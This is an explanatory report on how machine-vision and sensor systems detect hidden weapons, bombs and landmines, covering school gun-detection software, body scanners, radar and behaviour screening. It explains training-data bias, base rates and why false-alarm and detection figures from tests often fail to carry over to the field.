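# Detecting hidden explosives and weapons with machine vision: training-data bias and false alarms

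## What threat detectors do and how their errors are counted

A threat detector is a computer program that marks an image, a video or a sensor reading as showing a weapon or an explosive. Its developers take a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, and adjust it on thousands of examples that people have labelled, rather than writing rules for what a gun looks like. Schools, transit agencies, police forces and armies run such detectors on camera video, signals from walk-through scanners and drone photographs of the ground.

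In all of these settings, nearly everyone and everything that passes the sensor is harmless, and the rare threat is often hidden under a coat, in a bag or in the soil. The National Research Council's *Existing and Potential Standoff Explosives Detection Techniques* (2004), a committee report for the US military research agency DARPA, describes the problem as a weak signal in a noisy environment. The noise also changes from place to place and hour to hour, so a device that does very well in the laboratory may do poorly in the field. Even a small error rate produces many false alarms in a large crowd. At a sporting event with 500,000 spectators, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 5,000 false alarms.

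### Three different tasks

Visual gun detection software searches ordinary camera video for a gun in plain view, so it can detect a gun only once the gun is out and a camera is pointing at it. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot two schoolmates, one fatally, while such software was running on the school's cameras. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, the vendor, Omnilert, confirmed that nobody had brandished the weapon in view of a camera running the software.

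An entry scanner is a walk-through portal that measures signals from a person and their bags and flags likely weapons. One such portal, Evolv Express, uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to register the size, shape and composition of hidden objects, according to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), written when the US Federal Trade Commission accused the manufacturer of false claims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quotes the commission as stating in its complaint that these scanners detect only metallic objects. Other scanners use X-rays or millimetre waves to form images through clothing or luggage. *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (Olmos, Tabik and Herrera, 2017) notes that research on automatic gun detection traditionally used such images before turning to ordinary video.

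Searching terrain for mines and munitions is a separate task, with no crowd and no person to stop. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) uses colour photographs of two types of small mine lying on grass or gravel. Colour images suit targets that are visible on the surface. For buried or metallic targets, surveyors use magnetometers, ground-penetrating radar and similar instruments. Survey teams use an alarm to decide where to look first, and the slow work of clearance still follows.

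People who buy or regulate these products often treat these tasks as one. An Education Week story (2026) on state bills to require weapons detection at school entrances described the new systems as a mix of AI software, cameras and electromagnetic sensors, and named Evolv, ZeroEyes and Omnilert as sellers. Evolv makes entry scanners, while ZeroEyes and Omnilert sell camera software, which a school cannot use to detect a gun inside a backpack. In an Education Week survey in spring 2026, 25% of respondents reported AI monitoring of security cameras, and 21% reported passive screening systems that identify weapons without metal detectors.

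### From image to response

When a camera films a school corridor, the software receives the video as a series of still frames, most of which show nothing of interest. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (Qi, Tan and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which the camera first checks whether anything is moving, and the search for guns starts only if something is. This prevents false alarms from fixed objects in an empty scene.

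The software then picks out candidate regions, rectangles of the frame that might contain a gun. Olmos and colleagues compared two methods. Sliding a window across the picture and classifying every position took 1.5 seconds for a small image, too slow for live video. A method that first proposes a limited number of likely regions took about 0.19 seconds for a larger image.

The detector gives each candidate region a score, usually between 0 and 1, that is higher the more the region resembles the guns in the training images. This score is not the probability that someone is armed. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, which Olmos and colleagues set between 0.7 and 0.9 when they tested on video. Because a single frame can produce a high score by accident, most designs also require repeated detections. Olmos and colleagues required detections in five successive frames.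 The system of Qi and colleagues tracks the object and must classify it as a gun more than three times before sending the cropped image to a server, where a larger classifier checks it again.

A threat detector produces alarms, meaning any output that asks a person to check or act (vendors also say "alert"). In Baltimore County, Maryland, trained reviewers in the school district's safety department validate or cancel each alarm and notify police only if they validate it, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). ZeroEyes instead sends the image to reviewers at its own operations centre. CBS Colorado's *27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns* describes a similar arrangement in a Colorado district that began using IntelliSee in August 2026, where the vendor's team alerts police and the school after validation.

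The last step is the response, which can go ahead even after human reviewers have correctly cancelled an alarm. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, on 20 October 2025, the software raised an alarm at 7:04 p.m. and reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. The principal, who had received the alarm but not noticed the cancellation, reported the alarm to a police officer assigned to the school at 7:17. Officers arrived at 7:23 and, as The Baltimore Banner reported, drew their guns on a student who had been holding a bag of chips.

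An entry scanner works in much the same way, but on a measured signal instead of a frame, and its operators usually know the threshold as a sensitivity setting. At any threshold, some harmless objects will score above it and some real threats below it. The National Research Council illustrates this with an imaginary sensor whose readings average 10 without an explosive and 15 with one, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. If the readings follow a bell curve, a threshold of 12 triggers an alarm for about 98% of explosives and about 9% of harmless cases. Raising the threshold to 14 cuts false alarms to about 0.4% of harmless cases but misses a quarter of the explosives. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the percentage of threats detected against the percentage of harmless cases that trigger alarms, for every possible threshold. Engineers use it to compare detectors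 without committing to one setting.

After an Evolv scanner failed to flag a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity and then had a false alarm rate of 50%, the FTC alleged.

### How a classifier learns

Training starts with images in which people have labeled every weapon by drawing a box around it. The classifier produces an answer for each image. The training program measures how far that answer is from the label, then slightly shifts the classifier's internal numbers, of which there may be millions, in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many passes through the collection, the answers mostly agree with the labels. Developers rarely start with an untrained network. Olmos and colleagues, for example, took a network already trained on about 1.28 million pictures of everyday things and adapted it with 3,000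 images containing pistols.

Harmless examples matter as much as guns in training. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, merged two public collections into a set of 14,336 images with 12,592 weapons marked with boxes. One collection also contained phones, banknotes, wallets and cards in people's hands. They removed the labels for these objects but kept the pictures, so that any "weapon" the classifier found there counted as an error during training. These pictures are called hard negatives, which are harmless examples that resemble a threat. Qi and colleagues gathered some of their hard negatives by collecting objects that their cameras had wrongly reported as guns.

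A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups, whether or not it relates to weapons. Olmos and colleagues examined the false alarms of an early version of their pistol detector and found that most included white background as part of the pistol. Most of their training pictures of pistols also had a white background.

Developers measure a detector's performance on labelled images kept out of training. Dumitru and Spînu set aside 2,191, from the same two collections as their training images. Developers score the detector against the labels, which can be wrong. Lekhak and colleagues checked an existing mine dataset frame by frame and corrected missing, false and misplaced bounding boxes. After the corrections, the measured score of one family of detectors rose by 15 to 20 percentage points on familiar scenes.

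### Counting the errors

Every case a detector processes falls into one of four groups, depending on whether there is a threat and whether there is an alarm. Olmos and colleagues published all four counts for their best detector on 608 single images, before applying the five-frame rule. A detection in an image counts as an alarm here.

| | Pistol in the image | No pistol in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
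| Alarm | 304 | 57 | 361 |
| No alarm | 0 | 247 | 247 |
| Total | 304 | 304 | 608 |

Four measures follow from the table:

- The detection rate is the share of real threats that trigger an alarm: 304 of 304, or 100%. Engineers also call it sensitivity or recall.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm: 57 of 304, or about 19%. Some publications give its complement, specificity, which is 81% here.
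- Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats: 304 of 361, or 84%.
- The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of screened cases that are real threats before any alarm: 304 of 608, or 50%.

The false alarm rate is the 57 errors divided by all harmless images, while the share of alarms that are false is the same 57 errors divided by all alarms, or 16%. The two are easy to confuse, and in this test they are close. When threats are very rare, they differ widely, and a detector with a low false alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Day to day, a building's staff experience the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November 2026 on a school that switched its system off because it kept mistaking everyday items for guns.

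Experimenters choose the base rate in a published test, as the National Research Council stresses, and precision depends on it. Dumitru and Spînu report a precision of 94.3% and a detection rate of 90.2%, which are good results for their test images. But only 444 of those 2,191 images were free of weapons, so about four in five contained one. Weapons are far rarer in a school corridor, so the precision figure does not apply there.

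Accuracy, the share of all cases that the detector gets right, is even more misleading when the base rate is low. In the table above it is 551 of 608, or 91%. If 10,000 people enter a building and one of them carries a gun, a device that never raises an alarm is useless but has an accuracy of 99.99%. A detector that finds the gun but also stops 100 harmless people has a lower accuracy, 99%. Qi and colleagues reached 97.83% on a nearly even mix of 998 gun images and 980 others, where accuracy is more informative. Their other figures imply that the detector still misclassified roughly 40 of the 980 harmless images, about 4%, as guns, and they describe the problem of hard look-alikes as unsolved.

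Error rates can also be confusing because they may refer to boxes, images, video clips, people or days of operation. Research papers on object detection often report mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision over all thresholds and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the labelled one sufficiently, commonly by half. mAP is useful for comparing models but is little help to a security manager who needs to know how often the system will raise an alarm. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes a measure closer to that, the share of images without fire or smoke that receive at least one box at a fixed score.

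Requiring a detection to persist for several frames before raising an alarm also changes the error count. In the fire-and-smoke part of their system, Dumitru and Spînu found that the raw detector raised at least one false alarm in 13 of 25 harmless clips and caught all 24 real fires. With the persistence rule, only one of the 25 harmless clips produced a false alarm, but the system missed one fire. Results for single images therefore do not translate directly into results for a running system. At the speed Olmos and colleagues measured, one camera supplies about 458,000 frames a day, so without such a rule, even one false alarm in 10,000 frames would mean about 46 a day.

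Records from deployed systems mostly cover the top row of the table. Baltimore County's software has sent staff thousands of alarms since 2023, and The Baltimore Banner reports that a state inspector general found fewer than 1% required a call to police. KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security* reports that ZeroEyes said it had sent clients about 4,000 alarms in 2026 and that more than 160 of them, or about 4%, led to apprehensions. The two percentages are not comparable, because Baltimore County counts alarms the software sends to staff, while ZeroEyes counts those that remain after its own reviewers have looked. Neither a call to police nor an apprehension proves that there was a gun. Neither log includes weapons that pass without an alarm, so the detection rate has to come from tests with known weapons.

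## What an image can show of a bomb or weapon hidden on a person

An ordinary camera records light reflected from the outermost surface in view. If a person is wearing a coat, the image shows the coat's colour, folds and shape but almost nothing of what is underneath. A classifier searching the video must therefore rely on indirect signs of a hidden bomb: bulk under the clothing, a walk altered by a heavy load, or nervous behaviour. But winter clothing and pregnancy also add bulk, luggage and illness also change how people walk, and many travellers are nervous.

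More training does not remove this limit, because the information is missing from the picture. Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have the same limit. They may describe a coat better than an older classifier could, but they work from the same pixels. Since 2005, US agencies and university groups have tried radar, millimetre waves, infrared, terahertz and hyperspectral imaging to look beneath clothing. None of these efforts produced a public test in which ordinary video reliably revealed a hidden explosive.

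The Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Standoff Explosives Detection Technology Demonstration Program* (2008) covers a large, seven-year US programme to detect bombs from a distance at concerts, hockey games and similar events. The programme used millimetre-wave, terahertz and infrared sensors, rather than ordinary video, to find objects on the body. Standard cameras gave a wider view of the crowd and helped police match an alarm from another sensor to the right person. Software searched the video for abandoned bags and unusual behaviour, using rules that its users defined.

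The same document divides the technology into anomaly detectors, which detect a concealed object or a large amount of metal, and chemical detectors, which detect the signature of an explosive or its ingredients. The programme concentrated on anomalies in the near term. An anomaly is much weaker evidence than an identification. The National Research Council gives the example of a suspicious image that could show either an explosive vest or a back brace. An imaging sensor can detect a device's shape but not its molecules. Even a correct chemical identification may not indicate a bomb, since nitroglycerin is also a heart medicine. The committee therefore recommended combining different kinds of sensors.

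### Radar measurements of gait and bulk

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo. Moving arms and legs shift the echo's frequency, so a radar can measure how a person walks. Greneker (2005), in *Very low cost stand-off suicide bomber detection system using human gait analysis*, proposed using this to screen people 500 to 1,000 feet (about 150 to 300 metres) from a checkpoint. He preferred radar to video because he expected it to depend less on lighting and to work when a robe covers the legs. To test the idea, his team recorded one volunteer wearing an inert vest weighing about 35 pounds (16 kilograms). A test on one person could show that a load changes the echo, but it could not establish a detection rate or a false alarm rate, which would include how often the system flags people who limp or are carrying a child.

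In November 2009, the US military tested a radar system called CounterBomber on thirty volunteers, who walked through a desert site and an urban one at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, with and without simulated devices, according to Candelaria (2009), in *Counter Bomber Test helps Washington*. The software relied on body mass, and its first version, from July 2008, located only male bombers. The 2009 tests followed an upgrade meant to make it work for women too. The Army sent the data to JIEDDO, the Pentagon's bomb-defeat organisation, but did not publish error rates. In Gizmodo's *Army Uses Radar to Spot Suicide Bombers From 100 Yards*, a representative of the manufacturer declined to give numbers but claimed the system did much better than airport scanners, whose false alarm rate he put at 40%.

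Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, did publish figures for a different radar, in Mitchiner's *Detection of Suicide Bomber Threat Using a Dual Radar System*. A person stands between two radars for about six seconds while a neural network analyses the echoes and decides without human help. The system is built to detect shrapnel rather than the explosive. The team ran 595 tests on sixteen people of widely varying height and weight, who wore a vest with a target on the front, the back, both or neither.

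Overall, the system was correct about 95% of the time. In 18% of tests it missed a target on one side of the body, and in three tests (0.5%) it missed targets on both. Mitchiner treats only those three tests as real misses, because an alarm on either side is enough to stop a person. But that count leaves out anyone who carried a target on one side only and set off no alarm.

The false alarm figures have a similar problem. The system wrongly reported a target on one side in 8% of tests. That percentage includes tests with targets on both sides, where a false alarm was impossible, so the rate was higher in the remaining tests. The volunteers had also emptied their pockets of phones and other items and taken off their jewellery, so the trial gives little idea of how the radar would perform on people arriving at a stadium with their belongings.

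### Millimetre-wave images

Millimetre waves have frequencies between 30 and 300 gigahertz and pass through most clothing. The human body emits them. A passive scanner forms an image from this emission and from background radiation, and an object that emits or reflects differently from skin stands out. An active scanner sends out its own waves, which gives a cleaner image but has raised more privacy objections.

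*Using machine learning to detect and localize concealed objects* (López-Tapia, Molina and Pérez de la Blanca, 2018) is the most detailed public test of a learned classifier on passive images. The researchers collected 3,309 images of 33 people, each image only 125 by 195 pixels. The person wore one or two of twelve test objects in 2,846 images and none in the other 463. Objects generally appeared as lighter areas on the body, but some areas with no object also looked lighter. The researchers cut each image into 3,476 overlapping patches, described each patch by its pattern of light and dark, and trained several kinds of classifier to score the patches. The best was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees.

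With its threshold set for a good compromise, the random forest found 94% of the objects but also wrongly marked an average of four patches per image. Stopping everyone with a marked patch would mean stopping many people who carried nothing. When the researchers lowered the threshold far enough to find every object, up to a tenth of the patches were false detections, and they judged the model useless at that setting.

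The classifier did much worse at detecting whether a person was carrying anything at all, which is the more relevant question for a guard. At the threshold where it missed objects and raised false alarms at equal rates, it was right about slightly more than 68% of images with an object and the same share of images without one. At that setting, about 320 of every 1,000 people carrying nothing would trigger an alarm.

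Even these results come from favourable conditions. López-Tapia and colleagues divided the collection by image, not by person, so the test images almost certainly showed people who also appeared in training. The volunteers wore the objects outside their clothes so that the researchers could use ordinary photographs to mark where each object was. The researchers think this does not matter because the waves pass through cloth.

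The classifier detects anomalies, and a person has to find out what they are. Alongside a simulated gun and a cutter, the set of objects included bags of sugar and flour, frozen peas and a bottle of water. The researchers chose them because they respond to millimetre waves similarly to real threats. All the objects carried the same label, so a bottle of water under a shirt counts as a correct detection.

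The learned method still found a larger share of objects than an older method that separated body, background and object by brightness. The older method found 13% of the objects in 200 images from the same collection, while the learned method found 47% in its worst run, which used 30 images. The researchers believe the learned method did better because it applies more generally and depends less on image quality.

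Later projects use active sensors. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Standoff Detection of Concealed Threats* describes HIVE, a neural network that searches three-dimensional millimetre-wave images of people as they walk past and marks threats on their bodies or in their bags. The laboratory presents it as a tool for transit stations, where stopping everyone is impractical. A 2023 poster from SENTRY, a research centre at Northeastern University in Boston, describes a network that predicts the position and shape of large metal guns on the torso. It worked on simulated radar images, which is an early stage of development, well short of a trial on people in their own clothes. The group listed more body shapes and video among its next steps.

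### Infrared, terahertz and hyperspectral images

Thermal infrared cameras record heat radiation from the surface of clothing. An object between skin and cloth can block some of the body's warmth and leave a cooler patch on the outside. The image shows only the difference in temperature, not the material that caused it, so a wallet or a fold of thick fabric may also leave a mark. In the Department of Homeland Security's programme, trained operators rather than software interpreted these images, scanning the crowd for anomalies.

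Terahertz radiation lies between millimetre waves and infrared. Like millimetre waves, the lower part of the range passes through clothing, fog and rain, so *Suicide bomber detection* (Alexander, Callejero and colleagues, 2009) considers it for military checkpoints. Developers have mostly advertised speed and distance. *NJIT physicist sees terahertz imaging as ultimate defense against terrorism* (2010), a press release, describes an experimental camera that produced terahertz images at video rate and might "one day" scan airport passengers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a passive video imager that worked at 16 to 28 metres, according to iHLS's *New Video Imaging Technology Detects Threats Remotely*. Working distance helps in choosing a site, but it does not measure how many threats the device finds or how many harmless people it flags.

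Hyperspectral imaging is closer to ordinary photography. A normal colour camera records three broad bands of light, while a hyperspectral camera records many narrow ones, so it can distinguish two fabrics that look identical to the eye. It can find an object beneath the fabric only if some of the light passes through the cloth and back. NIST researchers therefore began by measuring the optical properties of common fabrics and threat objects. *Investigation of the potential use of hyperspectral imaging for stand-off detection* (Barnes and Allen, 2011) reports these measurements at wavelengths from 250 to 2,500 nanometres, from ultraviolet through visible light to short-wave infrared. A follow-up, *The evaluation of hyperspectral imaging for the detection of person-borne threat objects* (Barnes, Neira and Allen, 2012), covered 400 to 1,700 nanometres.

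Measurements of fabric can show whether there is a signal to detect, but estimating error rates requires trials on people. Hyperspectral imaging of objects under cloth was still in development in 2023, when an Army award of about $1.3 million, listed by Inknowvation, funded work on a system that would use deep learning to find them. According to the project summary, terahertz, millimetre-wave, X-ray, radar and infrared systems had not come into wide use, partly because of their performance and cost.

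### Programmes that combined several sensors

Each sensor has weaknesses, so two US programmes tried to combine several. In July 2006 the Department of Homeland Security gave Northeastern University a contract worth $1,305,181 for a project called BomDetec, as Sampson reported in The Huntington News, a student newspaper. The plan was to put video, radar, X-ray backscatter and terahertz sensors in a van that could watch a parade route or checkpoint from more than ten metres away. The sensors would first pick out a suspicious person, then check for something under the clothing, then confirm it.

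The project's leader, Carey Rappaport, told Sampson that the work would remain inactive until the department found more money. Public accounts of BomDetec describe its design but give no detection rate or false alarm rate for the combined system. Rappaport later concentrated on one of the four ideas, millimetre-wave radar. In Mobility Engineering's *System Could Detect Concealed Person-Borne Bombs at a Distance*, he explains that he chose it after looking into X-rays and other methods.

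The US military fielded a system called the Standoff Suicide Bomber Detection System. It combined a visible-light camera with two infrared imagers and a terahertz imager, all commercially available, and the military hoped to detect a bomb vest from up to 100 metres away, according to Defense One's *This Tool Could Sniff Out a Paris Bomb* (2015). The system raised no automatic alarm. Operators looked for dark areas where the image of the body should have been continuous, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, which relayed the Defense One report. At a demonstration in Virginia, the subject stood in a booth that blocked sunlight, which can interfere with the terahertz sensor.

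Lopez (2015) describes the same demonstration in *Smaller Joint Improvised-Threat Defeat Agency tackles new challenges*. The sensors showed an unexplained shape under the man's robe. An analyst about 200 feet away concluded from the screens that he was wearing an explosive device, and one of the engineers remarked, "He looks fit to shoot." The scientists hoped that adding a hyperspectral sensor would help identify materials and reduce false alarms, which suggests that they too thought the shape alone was not enough to identify a bomb.

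A team had already used the system for 18 months to screen people entering a base in Afghanistan. It caught nobody with a bomb, and attackers struck the base within weeks after the team left. An engineer suggested to Lopez that the equipment had scared attackers away. That is possible, but the evidence is one attack at one base, and its timing could be a coincidence. Like the alarm logs from schools, the deployment could not provide a detection rate. It could have provided a false alarm rate, but the published accounts do not include one.

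The Air Force ran a more controlled comparison of nine systems in September and October 2008 at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts. AFCEA's *Putting the Plug into Person-borne Bombs* describes the protocol. A hundred people in loose clothing walked towards and away from each system in groups of ten. Seven people in each group wore simulated devices and three wore blanks. The evaluators scored detection and false alarms separately, which was sensible because a machine that raised an alarm for everyone would have had a precision of 70%.

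The results went into a 90-page report for JIEDDO, and the official in charge declined to discuss them publicly for security reasons. The military had wanted a system in place for the Iraqi elections in January 2009, but it found the candidates too expensive and too far from ready, with many still prototypes. The Air Force office bought metal detectors instead.

### Behaviour as evidence

Behaviour is the only kind of sign that ordinary video can record directly, and airport officers have looked for it on a large scale. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) in 2003. By the 2012 financial year, it had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. They watched queues and scored passengers much as an automated threat detector would, giving points for each sign of stress, fear or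 deception and flagging anyone whose total exceeded a threshold. Flagged passengers went through a search and a conversation, and sometimes on to a police officer.

*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covers four reviews of research on judging from behaviour whether someone is lying. Together the reviews drew on more than 400 studies. On average, people's judgements were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One review found no difference in accuracy between people with professional training, such as police officers, and people without it. Some research found that liars in experiments tended to move less, although many people expect them to fidget more.

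A 2011 study for the Department of Homeland Security supported SPOT. It compared 23,265 passengers whom officers had selected using SPOT with 71,589 selected at random, and found more "high-risk" passengers in the SPOT group. But the study counted passengers as high-risk if they carried a false document or a prohibited item, or if police arrested them, and carrying a false document is a poor proxy for carrying a bomb. The officers also knew which passengers had been selected at random, which could have affected how they treated them. GAO considered the study inconclusive and recommended limiting SPOT's funding until better evidence existed. The department disagreed with GAO's analysis and rejected the recommendation. By then, SPOT had cost about $900 million.

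Skift, citing GAO, reported that SPOT referrals led to 1,083 arrests in the programme's first four and a half years, none of them on terrorism charges. The arrests therefore cannot show that the method finds people who intend an attack. They also do not prove that the officers missed a terrorist, since there may have been none to find.

GAO also reviewed a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Airport security officials there questioned passengers chosen for their behaviour more often than passengers chosen at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers instead compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They attributed the original result mainly to profiling.

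Software might observe behaviour more consistently than people. GAO judged that early research on automated systems that combine body movement, vocal stress and brief facial expressions was more promising than unaided observation. Even if software measured these signs consistently, they might not indicate an intention to attack. A classifier trained on officers' past decisions would learn their patterns of selection, including any profiling.

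TSA later shortened its list of signs to 36 and looked for research to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA had cited and found that only three offered valid evidence for the signs. Twenty-eight of the 36 had no valid support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), testimony to Congress, reports that TSA abolished the separate post of behaviour detection officer during the 2017 financial year and moved the staff into ordinary screening. Ordinary screeners could still refer passengers who showed signs of stress, fear or deception, but by August 2019 the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) reported that TSA had largely stopped making such referrals.

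## Finding mines, munitions and buried bombs in images of terrain

Some explosives lie in plain view. Rockets, aircraft and artillery scatter small mines over fields and roads. Cluster munitions release many small bombs, called submunitions, some of which fail to explode and remain on the ground. A drone can photograph these objects, so developers can train a classifier on pictures of the explosive itself, or of an inert copy, instead of relying on indirect signs such as a bulky coat.

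In 2024, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,279 people, according to *Landmine Monitor* figures that Lekhak and colleagues cite. Civilians made up 90% of the casualties whose status was known. Contamination has also held back the recovery of farming in Ukraine. Clearance is slow and dangerous, and a drone with a colour camera lets a team look at suspected land before anyone walks on it.

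### What an image shows, and how the signs fade

Whether a person or a classifier can recognise a mine on the surface depends largely on how many pixels it fills. That number falls with the square of the flight height, so doubling the height leaves a quarter of the pixels. Baur and Nitsche (2025), in *A False-Positive-Centric Framework for Object Detection Disambiguation*, examined colour images from flights at 12 metres, where one pixel covered 0.21 centimetres of ground. Every item had a recognisable shape and size once it filled about 125 pixels. At 12 metres, 125 pixels cover a square just over two centimetres wide, but at 4 centimetres per pixel, the coarsest resolution they tried, they cover one about 45 centimetres wide, much larger than many anti-personnel mines.

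An object can be easy to see and still cause false alarms. Baur and Nitsche point out that the PMN-1 mine, a short black cylinder, looks like a hockey puck from above, while a mortar round has a distinctive outline even in coarse images. They therefore grade each sighting as an anomaly, an identifiable anomaly or a unique identifiable anomaly, and expect fewer false alarms with each higher grade.

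Plants and soil gradually hide surface items. In Baur and Nitsche's test field of 143 items, the number visible from the air varied between 31 and 143 over two and a half years as teams buried some and vegetation covered others. Baur (2025), in *Towards Operational UAS-Based Landmine Detection*, developed a model that uses a three-dimensional map of the surface to estimate what share of items a detector will find beneath the vegetation. A survey team could use it to choose the season for a flight or mark areas where photographs show little.

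A thermal camera can sometimes detect mines that a colour camera cannot see. A mine and the soil around it warm and cool at different rates, so the ground above a shallow mine may be slightly warmer or cooler than its surroundings. This difference changes through the day, disappears when the two temperatures cross, and is weaker for deeper mines. Butt, Naveed and Javed (2024), in *UAV-based detection of landmines using infrared thermography*, report an accuracy of nearly 88% for a thermal camera on a drone, with particularly good results in the evening, but an accuracy figure does not separate missed mines from false alarms.

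For *Comparing Surface Landmine Object Detection Models on a New Drone Flyby Dataset*, Agrawal-Chung and Moin (2024) photographed scale models of two Russian surface mines, the POM-2 and POM-3. Thermal images did not help when heavy vegetation covered the mines. In ordinary images taken from 10 metres up, the scale models almost blended into the background.

The only visible sign of a buried bomb may be disturbed soil. Freshly dug earth can differ from the ground around it in colour, texture and moisture, but rain, wind, traffic and new growth gradually remove the difference. Farmers, animals and road crews also dig, so even clearly disturbed soil is weak evidence of a bomb.

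### Comparing sensors on one test field

The Demining Research Community, a non-profit organisation, runs the test field in Pawnee, Oklahoma, with Oklahoma State University. In June 2023 the partners laid out about 143 inert mines, submunitions, other munitions and improvised explosive devices (IEDs), according to *A UAV-Based VNIR Hyperspectral Benchmark Dataset for Landmine and UXO Detection* (2025). They left some on the surface, half-buried some and buried others at various depths, and recorded each position by GPS.

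*A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares 34 datasets from this field. Ordinary colour images from drones revealed 94.8% of the surface items, the best result of any sensor, and 45.4% of the targets counted as uniquely identifiable.

Detection of buried items depended on their material. Handheld metal detectors and magnetometers found more than 95% of items containing iron or steel but fewer than 10% of plastic ones. Only ground-penetrating radar found buried plastic items, detecting 55.6% from a cart and 18.2% from a drone. The Demining Research Community's data catalogue shows that the cart and the drone carried different radars over different plots, so flight height may not explain the whole gap.

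The 94.8% describes how much information the images contain, and a classifier may well find less. The study used Baur and Nitsche's grades, which depend on human judgement. In grading their own images, they inspected each item at its known position and left out anything that soil or plants covered completely. A detector on a real survey has to search the whole image without knowing whether or where there is a mine.

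The field is also very crowded, with an item for every 1.7 square metres. Its 25 rows are one metre apart and its six columns two metres apart, so the grid covers about 240 square metres. Precision measured there would be of little use to a team surveying a farm where most of the ground is empty. The number of false alarms per hectare of empty land would be more useful. At one false alarm per 100 square metres, for example, a team would have to check 100 harmless spots in every hectare.

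### Tests on ground absent from training

Baur, Steinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Applying Deep Learning to Automate UAV-Based Detection of Scatterable Landmines*, trained a classifier on drone images of the PFM-1, a small plastic "butterfly" mine, and the casing that carries it. The images came from seven flights over grass and rubble. Lekhak and colleagues put the sample at 183 image crops. When Baur's team trained on a random 70% of the data and tested on the rest, the mean average precision was 0.993. It fell to 0.715 when they trained on six flights from 2019 and tested on a separate 2017 flight over rubble.

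The random split was easier because the training and test images came from the same flights, with the same ground and light. Testing on a separate flight was closer to how a survey team would use the detector. On an undated project page, Steinberg reports an accuracy of 92.0% after the team added more varied ground, clutter and mine positions. The team had yet to test the detector on active minefields in Afghanistan.

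Lekhak and colleagues ran a larger test, using images of inert or surrogate copies of two small mines, the PFM-1 and the PMA-2, filmed close to the ground. According to *MineInsight* (2025), the camera was an iPhone 13. Lekhak's team trained 35 detectors on 22,756 images from Italy, then tested them on 3,743 other Italian images and 4,436 from the United States. The Italian test images contained 1,056 labelled mines and the American ones 3,856, but these counts include the same mines in successive video frames.

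All 35 scored lower on the US images. Five of them show how differently they failed:

| Detector | Detection rate, Italy | Detection rate, US | Precision, Italy | Precision, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR-Large | 80.5% | 67.5% | 93.2% | 88.3% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 78.5% | 57.5% | 90.1% | 85.9% |
| YOLOv12-Small | 84.7% | 39.7% | 91.8% | 45.9% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 76.4% | 36.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
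| RT-DETR-XLarge | 70.2% | 18.4% | 92.8% | 54.0% |

YOLOv12-Small had the highest mean average precision of all 35 detectors on the Italian images but found only two in five mines in the US images. No detector in the YOLO families, which are popular because they are fast, found more than 43% of the US mines. A survey team that checked only D-FINE-XLarge's alarms in the US images would think it was working very well, because nearly all of them were correct, but it missed almost two-thirds of the mines.

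The researchers set each detector's threshold using Italian images, and the detectors might have found more mines in the US images with a lower threshold. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones from the same family. The test cannot show which change caused the losses, since the terrain, plants, slope, camera angle and appearance of the mines all changed together.

Part of the drop in an earlier version of this test came from a clerical error that swapped the labels of the two mine types in the original dataset's US images. A detector that correctly identified a PFM-1 was therefore marked wrong. Correcting the swap alone raised the average score of five YOLOv8 models trained on the original labels from 10.1% to 35.0% on US images. A large gap between the two countries remained after Lekhak and colleagues corrected all the labels.

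False alarms also rose, and the figures for YOLOv12-Small imply roughly 2 false boxes per 100 Italian images and about 40 per 100 US images. Some of these boxes surround real mines but are labelled with the wrong type or fit badly. The figures cannot be converted into false alarms per hectare because successive frames overlap heavily. Lekhak and colleagues say developers should examine false alarms per surveyed area before using such a detector in the field.

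Other collections cover a wider range of conditions. According to Lekhak and colleagues, *AMLID* (2025) has 12,078 images of 21 inert mines, taken from four heights, in two seasons and three kinds of light, but no separate test location. *MineInsight* includes 15 types of mine and 20 harmless distractor objects, which can serve as hard negatives. None of these tests measured detection on contaminated land in Ukraine, where a detector would have to find real mines among weathered debris and crops.

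### Roadside bombs

Unlike factory-made mines, IEDs have no standard appearance, and the people who place them usually hide them. A classifier trained on the shape of one device may therefore be of little use against the next. The Engineer reported that the 2020 butterfly-mine research team thought its method could be adapted in later work to map disturbed soil above IEDs. A test would have to include harmless digging to show whether the method could distinguish it from soil disturbed to bury an IED.

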